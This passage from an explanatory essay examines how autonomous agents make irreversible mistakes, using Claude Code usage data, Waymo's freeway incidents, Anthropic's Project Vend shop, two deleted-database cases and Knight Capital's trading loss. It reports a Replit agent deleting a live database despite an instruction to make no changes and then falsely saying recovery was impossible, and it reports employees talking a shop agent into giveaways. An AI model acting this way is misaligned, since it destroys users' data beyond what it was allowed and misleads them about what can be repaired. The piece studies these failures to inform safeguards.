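Even that figure would not measure how bad the mistake was. Suppose 1% of all actions are mistakes, and each reversible mistake costs £1 to repair. Over 1,000 actions, repairs cost about £10 on average. If each irreversible mistake costs £10,000, they add an average of £800, so 0.8% of the actions cause almost all of the loss. If each one costs £10, as a reminder sent to the wrong person might, they add an average of 80p.

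Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of different kinds of action from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although nobody can take back a sent email. Installing bug fixes on live websites averaged 3.6, although developers can usually restore the previous version. The scores are rough, but it makes sense that bug fixes scored higher, because a faulty fix can shut out thousands of customers before anyone reverses it.

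### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
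| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

This is some evidence that the agent can tell when a task is difficult. To avoid traps, an agent also needs to recognise danger, and a dangerous action can be easy. Deleting a database may take one short, unambiguous command. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it asks. The counts don't show how many mistakes the questions prevented.

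New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

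Watching an agent works well if somebody can repair what it has already done, but it doesn't help when an email goes out before the user can react. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That is reasonable for most actions, but a rule could require approval only for the irreversible ones. If software could reliably identify those actions, the rule would interrupt an agent about once in 125 actions, based on the rate of irreversible actions Anthropic reports.

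### The same driver on streets and freeways

With Waymo's taxis, we can compare two environments with largely the same agent in both. By June 2026 the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so that human drivers would have had. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

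An outside study also found a clear advantage, though a smaller one on a different measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind people usually report to the police.

These are good average-case results, but the human figures that Waymo uses for comparison leave out freeways. The cars have also changed since they drove many of those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

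Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, describes several ways to deal with a car that gets into difficulty on a city street. If the car meets conditions it can't handle, such as widespread snow, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", which may mean finding a safe place to pull over. It can also ask remote staff for information and suggestions, and they can look through its cameras and help it get around an obstruction. Other staff deal with collisions, retrieve the car or arrange another ride for the passenger.

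So the car can withdraw, and it has a mentor. But these procedures help only if the car uses them before it hits someone, because nobody can undo an injury.

### Into the construction zone

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following autumn, it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

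In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs about closed ramps and into freeway construction zones near Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled the software. The recall covered up to 3,871 vehicles, according to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026).

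Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Sataua reports that Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

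### What makes a freeway less forgiving

Speed is part of the answer. A car covers about 11 metres a second at 25 miles an hour and 29 metres a second at 65. If a remote assistant needed ten seconds to understand the scene, the faster car would travel nearly 300 metres in that time. It also has almost seven times as much kinetic energy to lose in a crash.

Stopping is also more dangerous at high speed. A faulty robotaxi in a city can stop and wait for help, but slowing or stopping suddenly on a highway is a hazard, according to an article republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. In Waymo's figures for ordinary streets, its advantage over human drivers is smallest in injury crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another. There were 88 of these, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. The figures count crashes whoever was at fault, so they don't show how often a following driver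 hit a Waymo car that had stopped or slowed.

The recall documents suggest another reason the fallback may fail. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars entered the construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the zone has no reason to pull over or call for help, and even one that does may have to choose between entering the zone and braking or swerving in fast traffic. On a quiet street, it could probably avoid both dangers by stopping.

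NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar problem with flooding, in which cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

Freeways also give developers fewer failures to learn from. In CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025), Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events happen less often there, so Waymo has fewer chances to test its system on rare situations. In Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving easy to learn but very hard to master without a human driver as a backup. In the formula *pfU*, a freeway may have a lower *p* than a street and still be more dangerous, because *U* is larger and developers have fewer examples to help them reduce *f*.

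Waymo could withdraw more easily than any of its cars could. It stopped freeway rides within days and kept the rest of its business, so the loss from the known flaw is now limited. Its first repair was less successful, because the cars entered construction zones again. The five entries in one day near Phoenix also illustrate that cars with the same software are liable to fail together when they meet the same closure.

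### A shop with persuasive customers

Customers often want the agent they deal with to make a bad bargain, whereas construction workers don't put out cones to trick cars. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, all Anthropic employees, over an office messaging system.

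The employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items, but they talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees and so qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

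Persuasion was only one reason the shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost, without having checked what they cost. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. With polite and honest customers, Claudius would have avoided the giveaways but still made these mistakes.

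For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the team used newer models and changed the way the shop worked:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item.
- It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- It could collect payment before ordering, so a customer who backed out couldn't leave it with unwanted stock.
- It still couldn't pay for purchases itself and had to go through a person.

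The shop then largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most useful changes. Collecting payment first works differently, by limiting the loss even when Claudius misjudges a customer.

The team also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

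Employees could still exploit the shop. One got both agents ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for the following January, with the shop paying the difference if prices rose. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, and the reporters found ways to get things for free.

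Anthropic doesn't know how much of the improvement came from each change. Some of it came from the customers, because by the second phase employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That lowers *p* without making the agent harder to persuade, and new customers could raise *p* again.

The losses stayed small because the shop owned little that anyone could talk Claudius out of, and because people could step in when it got into trouble. An agent just as eager to please would lose far more if it could sign large contracts and send the money itself.

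### Two deleted databases

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to exploit it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

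The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback function himself, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records he could recover.

The safeguard that failed was an instruction that the software did not enforce, and the agent was working directly on the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. He also promised a mode for discussing plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

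Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost a live database while using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers from a written description. By his own account, he had changed computers and left behind the file in which Terraform records what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. After he supplied the old file, the agent tried to clean up by having Terraform delete everything the file listed. That included the live site and its database, which held two and a half years of course records.

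Here the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon, which hosted the site, found another copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data about a day later. He then added protection against deletion, kept backups where Terraform couldn't reach them, and went back to running destructive commands himself.

In both cases, the data survived because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy. Grigorev's case was more dangerous because he didn't know about the remaining copy and had to rely on another company to find it.

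### Forty-five minutes of trading

Backups don't help when an agent's mistake is a deal with somebody else. On 1 August 2012, an automated trading program at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to a 2013 order against the company by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The program acted on its own and very fast, though it was not a modern AI agent.

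Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system happened to reuse the signal that switched it on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count and hadn't retested the function. On the morning of 1 August, the server received 212 customer orders and kept buying and selling. By the end, Knight had made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

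Several safeguards could have limited the damage:

- Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.
- Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

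Knight's attempt to undo the change made matters worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running the old function too, so more orders triggered it. Undoing a change, as the cloud repair system STRATUS does, helps only if the earlier state was safe, and Knight's earlier state still contained the old fault.

Knight could restore its software, but it could not undo most of its trades because each had somebody on the other side. It mostly had to get rid of the unwanted shares by trading again, at a loss. An automatic stop would have helped far more than any way of reversing the code. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have kept them to about $50 million.

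### Missing failures and missing recoveries

Cases like these show that a particular kind of failure can happen and which safeguard might have stopped it, but not how often it happens or what share of such failures people manage to repair. A developer who restores a file in five minutes has little reason to write about it, and a company that loses its customers' data may prefer to keep quiet.

These two gaps bias the apparent rate of permanent loss in opposite directions. Suppose agents delete 10,000 databases by mistake and the owners recover 9,900 of them. If owners publicise one recovery in 1,000 but one permanent loss in ten, there will be about ten published cases of each, and half of all deletions will look permanent when the true figure is 1%. If they instead publicise one recovery in ten and one permanent loss in 100, readers will see about 990 recoveries and a single loss, and permanent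 loss will look about ten times rarer than it is.

Waymo's record is more useful because it includes the number of miles driven, so we can calculate a crash rate. Even in driving, most companies don't publish their mileage, though US rules require them to report crashes involving automated driving systems, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes.

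A comparable record for coding agents would have to count runs as well as failures, and include the mistakes that somebody quietly repaired. Anthropic's study counts actions but doesn't record which were mistakes. The published cases describe mistakes, but they don't include the number of runs that went well.
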